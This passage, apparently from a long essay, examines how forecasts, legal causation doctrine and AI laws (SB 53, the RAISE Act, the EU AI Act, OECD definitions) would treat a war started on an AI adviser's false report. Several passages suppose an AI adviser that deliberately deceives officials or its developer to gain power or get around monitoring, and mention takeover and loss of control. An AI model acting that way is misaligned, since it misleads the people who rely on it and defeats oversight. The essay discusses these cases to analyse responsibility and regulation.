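This is probably the most practical suggestion in the debate. The prime minister's case involved no malice, but there was some incompetence, because nobody forwarded the letter, and there may have been strong incentives to hurry. Her successors can fix the handling of letters and negotiate for more warning time without settling which mattered more. Forecasters can't leave the cause unsettled, because a question about whether AI will cause a catastrophe has to resolve to yes or no.

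### What "caused by AI" means in a forecast

People in the field often give a "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, some mean human extinction, while others include lesser disasters. They may also disagree, without noticing, about what counts as AI causing a catastrophe.

The best-known attempt to collect careful forecasts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the tournament's 169 participants as either experts on dangers to humanity or "superforecasters" with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and it counted a fall in the world's population to below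 5,000 as extinction.

The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and of a nuclear one at 4%. For extinction caused by AI, the superforecasters' median was 0.38% and the AI experts' was 3%. These figures are dated, because participants made their last changes a month before ChatGPT appeared. Many of the superforecasters also doubted that AI would become very powerful this century. When a follow-up survey asked them to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070, their estimate of extinction from AI rose from about 0.2% to 1%. The experts' knowledge is also in doubt, because Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants.

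Under a but-for test, a nuclear war that began with a false AI report would be an AI catastrophe, because the war would not have happened without the report. It would not be one under a test that required AI to be the direct cause, since a person gave the order and nuclear weapons killed the victims. If AI had to contribute within a year of the catastrophe, the false report would qualify, but most of the slow damage in Kasirzadeh's story of 2040 would not.

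In explaining its forecast for an AI catastrophe, at least one team in the tournament argued that overconfident militaries would use AI in strategic planning without understanding it, and that this could lead to nuclear war. Another team thought AI might make a nuclear first strike more or less feasible. So the 2.13% may include some wars started on AI advice, though nobody can tell how much of that figure they account for.

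The forecasting site Metaculus chose narrower wording. In its *Ragnarök Question Series*, it asks whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be "due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode". The current forecast, from 468 people, is 25%. "Failure-mode" fits a system that misreads missile launchers, and probably one that lies about them. It fits poorly when a sound AI assessment frightens a leader into attacking, because the AI did not fail. It is unclear whether the term covers a case like Minab, where Maven may have passed on someone else's error while working as designed.

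The series has separate questions about nuclear war, pandemics and other causes. In one earlier set, the forecasts for six of the causes added up to 105%, even without engineered diseases. The total can't exceed 100% if each catastrophe has only one cause. Some forecasters may have counted the same disaster under two causes, or different people may have answered different questions without checking the sum.

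Another question would exclude many cases of misplaced trust. *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, a small prediction market about an AI killing at least a million people, counts only AI behaviour that its operators could not reasonably have predicted. It excludes incidents in which the operators knew the risks and ignored them. Militaries have known about automation bias for decades, so a war that resulted from it might not count. On Krueger's view, the rule would exclude most of the danger.

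A 2021 survey by Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett used a much broader definition. It asked researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among several explanations, including a takeover by a superintelligent system, two scenarios based on Christiano's 2019 essay, deliberate misuse, and war. The war option covered conflicts in which people killed deliberately but that would not have ended in catastrophe without AI. No explanation dominated the answers of the 75 researchers who replied. A prime minister's mistaken strike would count under this definition if the war that followed was bad enough, even though a human gave every order.

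### Broader outcomes in newer studies

Newer studies have also changed which outcomes people forecast. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up to the tournament with 22 people who were either worried or sceptical about AI. The worried group gave a median estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Their medians were much closer, at 40% and 30%, on the broader question of whether AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years through extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The longer period may explain much of the convergence, but the wider range of outcomes probably contributed.

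Slow loss of control is especially hard to put into a forecasting question. Jhrosenberg explained in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* that the organizers wanted to stay close to Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe, but struggled to find satisfactory criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia", and even more for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A government that has gradually lost the ability to refuse its adviser might fit either description, but it would be hard to say on what date this happened. Forecasts can therefore omit such outcomes because they are hard to judge rather than because they are unlikely.

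Thresholds also vary. A catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people in the tournament but only one million in the Delphi study, where financial losses could also qualify. This is one reason the tournament's forecasts for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%, while the Delphi experts gave 18 of their 24 categories a probability above 10%.

### Moving a war from one total to another

Suppose the tournament's superforecasters had put every nuclear war under "nuclear", including those that would begin with a false report from an AI. A but-for test could move wars that begin this way to "AI". The size of the effect depends on their share of all nuclear wars, and the shares below are invented.

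| Share of the nuclear risk that moves | "Nuclear" by 2100 | "AI" by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00% | 2.13% |
| One tenth | 3.60% | 2.53% |
| One quarter | 3.00% | 3.13% |

In the last row, AI overtakes nuclear weapons as the greater danger, although nobody has changed their estimate of how likely any war is. The sum is only a rough guide because it treats the two medians as if they came from one person.

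Classifying such a catastrophe differently would hardly change the extinction forecasts. The superforecasters thought AI was roughly ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100, and even a terrible nuclear war would probably leave far more than 5,000 survivors.

A change in the totals would not necessarily change what people do about the risks. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than an AI one, but when the organizers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, they gave the largest share to AI. They may have thought that AI risk had less funding relative to its size. When asked to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world with no existing spending on any of these dangers, they gave more to preventing nuclear war.

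Forecasters could avoid much of the confusion by estimating the overlap between AI risk and nuclear risk separately. They could estimate the chance of a nuclear war that would not have happened without a false AI report, and readers could then include it in either total, but not both. After such a war, someone would still have to judge whether the leader would have ordered the strike without the report. That would require secret government records, which might not have survived.

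## How the law treats the human decision in between

Courts have long had to judge whether someone would have acted differently without bad information. John Gardner's *Causation in the Law* explains that lawyers usually ask first whether the defendant's conduct contributed to the harm at all, and then whether it contributed in a way that makes the defendant responsible. Another person's decision matters most to the second question.

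### Whether the prime minister would have struck anyway

A false report from an AI adviser is a but-for cause of the strike if the southern prime minister would not have ordered it without the report. This is hard to establish because people usually decide for several reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the law* points out that it may be impossible to know whether someone would have decided differently without one of them. If the prime minister also had a general who wanted to strike and an angry public, she may not know herself whether she would have ordered the strike without the report.

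A civil court would still have to decide, yes or no, whether the report was a cause. The usual standard is "more likely than not", so the court would count the report as a cause if there was a 55% chance that she would have waited without it, but not if the chance was 45%.

The test also fails when two causes would each have been enough. If two companies' systems had independently reported an attack, one from satellite images and the other from radar, and either report would have convinced her, neither would be a but-for cause, because she would have acted on the other. The same difficulty arises in law when two hunters shoot a man at the same moment and either shot would have killed him. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, among others, proposed a different test, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient.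 Both reports pass this test. For example, the radar report, her fear of the north and her authority to give the order were together enough for a strike, but her fear and authority alone were not.

Passing either test does little to establish who is responsible. The strike could not have happened without the engineers who built the southern missiles, but nobody would sue them for the false report.

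### When a later decision breaks the chain

An intervening act can cut off the responsibility of people who acted earlier. Gardner gives the example of a police officer who comes to investigate a burglary and steals the owner's wallet. The officer was in the house because of the burglar, but a court is unlikely to hold the burglar responsible for the theft of the wallet.

Hart and Honoré gave the best-known account of such cases in their book *Causation in the Law* (1959). Summers (2018), in *Commonsense causation in the law*, quotes their rule that a "free deliberate and informed act" breaks the causal connection if the person intended to exploit the situation someone else created. Britain's highest court took a similar view in a case about a man who supplied a drug that killed its user. According to Inner Temple Library's *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the judges held that a supplier is never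 guilty of manslaughter if the user took the drug freely and was "a fully-informed and responsible adult".

In the version of the border crisis where the prime minister had planned the war for months, she is like the drug user. She knew what she was doing and used the AI system to do it, so its makers could argue that her choice ended their responsibility.

The honest error is different because the leader did not know that the launchers were on exercise. Her decision may also not have been free in the relevant sense, since she believed she was defending her country. In 1983 an English appeal court, drawing on Hart and Honoré, upheld the manslaughter conviction of a man who had used a girl as a shield while he shot at police officers. The officers fired back and killed the girl, but the court held that their self-defence did not break the chain of causation. Gardner suggests a more general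 principle, that people bear more of the risk of what others do when they gave them a reason to do it than when they merely gave them an opportunity. A false warning of attack gives a leader a reason to act.

If the AI deceived the prime minister, the case for disregarding her decision is stronger still. Gardner writes that a criminal court would treat people tricked into doing damage as "innocent agents" and hold the person who tricked them directly responsible. But only people and bodies such as companies and states can be responsible in law. A court that disregarded her decision could not punish the AI, so it would have to ask what the AI's developer or the army that bought it had done wrong.

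### How much she has to know

Whether a decision counts as informed depends on which facts the person has to know, a question raised by a recent English murder case. Peter Farquhar died in 2015 after taking whisky and a sedative, and the prosecution said that Ben Field had given him the whisky in order to kill him. Farquhar knew that it was whisky, but the trial judge told the jury that giving it to him could still be a cause of death unless Farquhar also knew that Field intended it to kill him. The Court of Appeal of England and Wales judgment *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026) records that a review commission referred the conviction back to the court on the ground that the judge had misdirected the jury about causation.

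An AI developer could make an argument like Field's. The prime minister knew she was reading a machine's assessment, and it may have included a warning at the bottom that the system can make mistakes. That warning seems too general to make her decision informed, because it would appear under every true report as well. If the developer had told her that one alarm in five was false, she would have chosen to take a known risk. The officers who planned to board the Chinese ship were in a worse position to make an informed decision than either Farquhar or the prime minister, because they apparently did not know that a chatbot was involved.

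The analyst did know, and circulated the report anyway. That was probably careless, but carelessness is less likely than deliberate wrongdoing to break the chain of causation. Gardner notes that even grossly incompetent medical treatment often leaves the original attacker responsible for the patient's death.

Many legal scholars reject Hart and Honoré's approach. Hart and Honoré claimed to describe how ordinary people think about causes, but they relied on their own sense of how people talk. The legal scholar Jane Stapleton has called judges' appeals to common sense "an empty slogan", and the dominant view is that judges' decisions about causation depend on legal policy. Summers replies that later psychological experiments broadly support the importance Hart and Honoré gave to abnormal events and free choices. He also stresses that describing how people assign blame does not show that courts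 should do the same. The doctrine is therefore a reasonable guide to how a judge might see the prime minister's decision, but legislators can choose another rule.

### Too much blame or too little

A court may also blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. The pilots took much of the blame, although years of automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

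The operator in the Tempe crash is another candidate. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber faced no charges. Blaming her was not unfair, but it didn't address the company's decision to put only one operator in the car. If boarding the Chinese ship had led to war, the analyst would have been the easiest person to blame.

Some philosophers worry about the opposite problem, a disaster for which nobody is to blame. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the makers of a machine that learns cannot always predict what it will do, and that it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they can neither predict nor control. He called the result a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon committed a war crime, he argued, it might be unfair to blame the programmer or the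 commander, and pointless to punish the machine.

Johannes Himmelreich replied in 2019 that the argument underestimates the commander. A commander doesn't control everything a soldier does either, but can be responsible for sending that soldier on the mission. The reply is even stronger for an AI adviser, because a person makes the final decision and other people have chosen how much to rely on the system, including whoever bought it and whoever decided that an armed boarding could go ahead without a second source.

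The report could still be wrong even if everyone had behaved sensibly. This happens with human advisers too, and people usually call it a tragedy and try to prevent the next one. AI may add a dispute in which a developer, an army and an analyst can each blame the others, and the evidence that would settle it is secret.

### California and New York

Legislators have mostly avoided these questions by listing the disasters they want developers to guard against. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report critical safety incidents, and the largest of those developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk.

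The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
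- acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that was a cyberattack, or that would have been murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Suppose the planned boarding of the Chinese ship had gone ahead and led to a war that killed thousands. The deaths would pass the threshold, but the chatbot did none of the three things. Being wrong about a nuclear cargo is not the same as helping someone make or release a nuclear weapon, and the chatbot didn't evade anyone's control.

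The law also sets a condition about human oversight. Officers were in charge of the operation, so there seems to have been some. A lawyer might argue that it was not "meaningful", a word the law does not define, because the officers did not know there was any AI output to oversee. The argument would fail anyway, because an honest mistake about cargo is not murder or any of the other listed crimes.

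SB 53 also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". That would probably cover a US military operation, unless the boarding was illegal. Even then the war would not count, because it fits none of the three descriptions.

Of the cases where an AI's bad advice starts a war, the law is most likely to reach the one in which the AI meant to mislead. If it misled officers to gain power, one could say that it had evaded its user's control. SB 53 also has a separate rule for models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring. This rule applies before anyone is hurt, provided the deception shows that the catastrophic risk has materially increased.

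New York's equivalent, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026). They report that the governor signed it in December 2025 and that an amendment agreed with legislators passed in March 2026. The act's definition of catastrophic risk, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), matches California's almost word for word, including the exception for the federal government, so the ship would not count there either.

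An earlier version of the bill, quoted in *RTFB the RAISE Act*, addressed human decisions directly. It held a developer responsible for harm by an "intervening human actor" only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and someone could reasonably have prevented it. That version also covered harm through the "use" of a nuclear weapon, whereas the present version covers only expert help with creating or releasing such a weapon. If the mistake about the ship's cargo had led to a nuclear war, the old wording might have applied. The developer would probably still not have been held responsible, because a nuclear launch is hardly a probable consequence of such a mistake.

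The amended definitions in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* no longer include intervening human actors, but the act preserves a developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for the harm. It has no standard for when that argument should succeed. Victims can't sue under the act for violations, but the attorney general can seek penalties for failures such as not reporting an incident, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

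### Europe and the OECD

The wording of European law fits bad advice much better. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, including a person's death. If a patient dies because an AI system misread a scan and a doctor then gave the wrong treatment, the death still counts, even though the doctor chose the treatment. A war that resulted from a chatbot's mistake would also fit this definition.

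However, the Act does not apply to AI systems to the extent that they are supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the chatbot was built for the US military, it is exempt. If it was a commercial product also sold in Europe, the Act covers the product in general, but its maker could argue that the mistake happened during military use. In either case, European officials would have little power to investigate an American operation in the Middle East.

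The EU also has a Code of Practice that helps the developers of the most capable models comply with the Act. It names four kinds of systemic risk: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Honest error is not on the list, although developers who sign the Code must look for other systemic risks. The entry on manipulation includes deceiving people who make high-stakes decisions, so it would cover a scheming adviser.

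The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has the broadest definition of an AI incident. Since 2024 it has defined one as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, such as injury to people. If the event could plausibly have led to harm but did not, it is an AI hazard. What happened to the ship was therefore a hazard, and would have been an incident if people had died. The OECD's definition helps governments compare their records, but it does not require anyone to report incidents or hazards.

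| Text | Would a war over the ship count? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | The chatbot did none of the three listed things |
| RAISE Act, earlier version | Only if the war was nuclear, and probably not then | A nuclear launch was not a probable consequence |
| RAISE Act, as amended | No | Same list as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act | Probably not | It fits "indirectly", but military use is excluded |
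| EU Code of Practice | Not under the four named risks | Honest error is not among them |
| OECD definition | Yes | Indirect harm is enough |

The strike in Minab killed more than 50 people, but SB 53 would exclude it for much the same reasons it would exclude a war over the ship. Under the OECD definition, the strike would be an AI incident if the use of Maven contributed to the deaths, which is still disputed.

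### A test on ten incidents

Definitions like these are meant to bring serious incidents to someone's attention. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) checked how well that works. They drew up eight criteria from existing AI rules and from fields such as public health and finance, then applied them to ten incidents. They found that five warranted an international response and two warranted an alert to other countries, and they discarded the other three.

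One of the discarded cases was the Israeli military's reported use of Lavender and another AI system to choose targets in Gaza. The first criterion is whether AI was a cause, and the second is whether the incident is of a kind the rules exclude. Gomez and colleagues used only the exclusions in existing law, so the case was excluded before the number of deaths was considered.

The military exclusion would also rule out the ship case. Without that exclusion, the case would probably lead to an alert, because the last criterion covers near misses that reveal a fault other systems may share. A war would probably have called for an international response. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that require anyone to report near misses, whereas aviation authorities investigate them without assigning blame.

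They also left out intent, partly because investigators can rarely establish it early. This suits cases like the prime minister's, where nobody could tell the next morning whether the AI had lied.

The same study criticizes SB 53 for counting only single incidents. Suppose 30 agencies each act on one false AI report, and each mistake kills two people. No single case passes California's threshold of 50 deaths, though together they kill 60 people. Cases with the same root cause would be grouped under the criteria of Gomez and colleagues. Grouping doesn't help with harm that has no clear beginning, so they suggest measuring the normal level of such harm and responding to an unusual rise. A defence ministry could do the same with the share of AI-assisted reports that later prove false.

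Ten incidents are too few to show how often the criteria would fail, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge some cases differently. Neither problem affects the military result, because it follows from the exclusion itself.

### Who would pay

The relatives of people killed in such a war might sue the company that made the AI, but a similar lawsuit has failed. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, victims' families sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992, holding that the law on wartime combat protected both the government and the companies. The court therefore did not need to decide whether the crew's decision had broken the chain of causation.

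The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes strict liability, under which developers would have to pay for catastrophic harm their models caused even if they had been careful. The threshold is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, major disruption of critical infrastructure or $1 billion in property damage, either in one event or over any 12 months, so many small failures could together reach it. Victims could sue without proving that the model was defective. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the AI "acted on its own", and users would be exempt.

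This would close much of the responsibility gap, since nobody would have to show that an engineer was careless. But a court would still have to decide whether the model caused the harm. A developer sued over the ship could argue that the officers' order was an intervening act. If that argument failed, the developer could owe damages for an entire war, which no company could pay. The threat of bankruptcy might make developers more careful about which armies they supply. It would have less influence on the army, which would pay nothing under the proposal and is better placed to check a report before acting on it.

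A narrower 2025 bill in the Rhode Island General Assembly would have made developers strictly liable to people other than the user when a model did something that would be negligent or otherwise wrongful if a human did it, and neither the user nor any intermediary had intended it or could reasonably have anticipated it. A later Rhode Island bill, *H 8052* (2026), includes a complete defence for a "capabilities failure", in which the model performs worse than its user expected but does nothing that would be wrongful if a human did it.

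Under the later bill, the developer's liability in the ship case would depend on how the chatbot made its error, which nobody has published. The developer would have a defence if the chatbot misread an ambiguous entry in the manifest, as a careful analyst might have done, but the defence would probably fail if the chatbot invented the cargo, because a human analyst who made up evidence would be at least negligent. That distinction seems sensible, but a court would need to know what the chatbot had read and written, and the military might refuse to release those records.

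### The case for narrow definitions, and for broad ones

Those who favour narrow definitions can argue that a developer should answer only for what it can control. A developer can test whether a model helps people make weapons or resists being switched off, but it cannot tell which of millions of answers a general will read or whether anyone will check it, and it may never see what happens on a classified network. Precise lists also make it clear to companies what they have to do. There is also a political reason for narrowness. California's governor vetoed a more ambitious bill in 2024, and an analysis for the California State Assembly described its successor, SB 53, as "much narrower than its predecessor". A state legislature is also badly placed to supervise the Pentagon.

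Developers control some of what happened in the ship case, so the argument from control is weaker than it looks. They can make a model cite the documents behind a claim, or indicate when it has none. They can also measure how often it misreads cargo manifests before selling it to an intelligence agency. These are ordinary quality controls, and SB 53 does not require them because it does not treat honest error as a possible cause of catastrophe.

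Broad definitions are also harder to evade. If a law applies only when nobody oversees the AI, adding a person who approves everything may be enough to avoid it. Requiring "meaningful" oversight is supposed to prevent this, but the word is hard to apply. At Minab, a commander apparently approved a target listed in the file as a naval facility, and lawyers could argue for years about whether that was meaningful oversight.

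The burden of a broad definition depends on its purpose. Making developers liable for every indirect contribution could ruin companies over decisions they had no part in, whereas requiring only a report would take a few hours' work and cause some embarrassment. It therefore makes sense to define incidents broadly for reporting and more narrowly for punishment, as aviation does with near misses. A reporting rule for military AI would have to bind the military itself, because the developer may never learn that its chatbot nearly started a war. The reports could go to inspectors general and to members of Congress cleared to read them.
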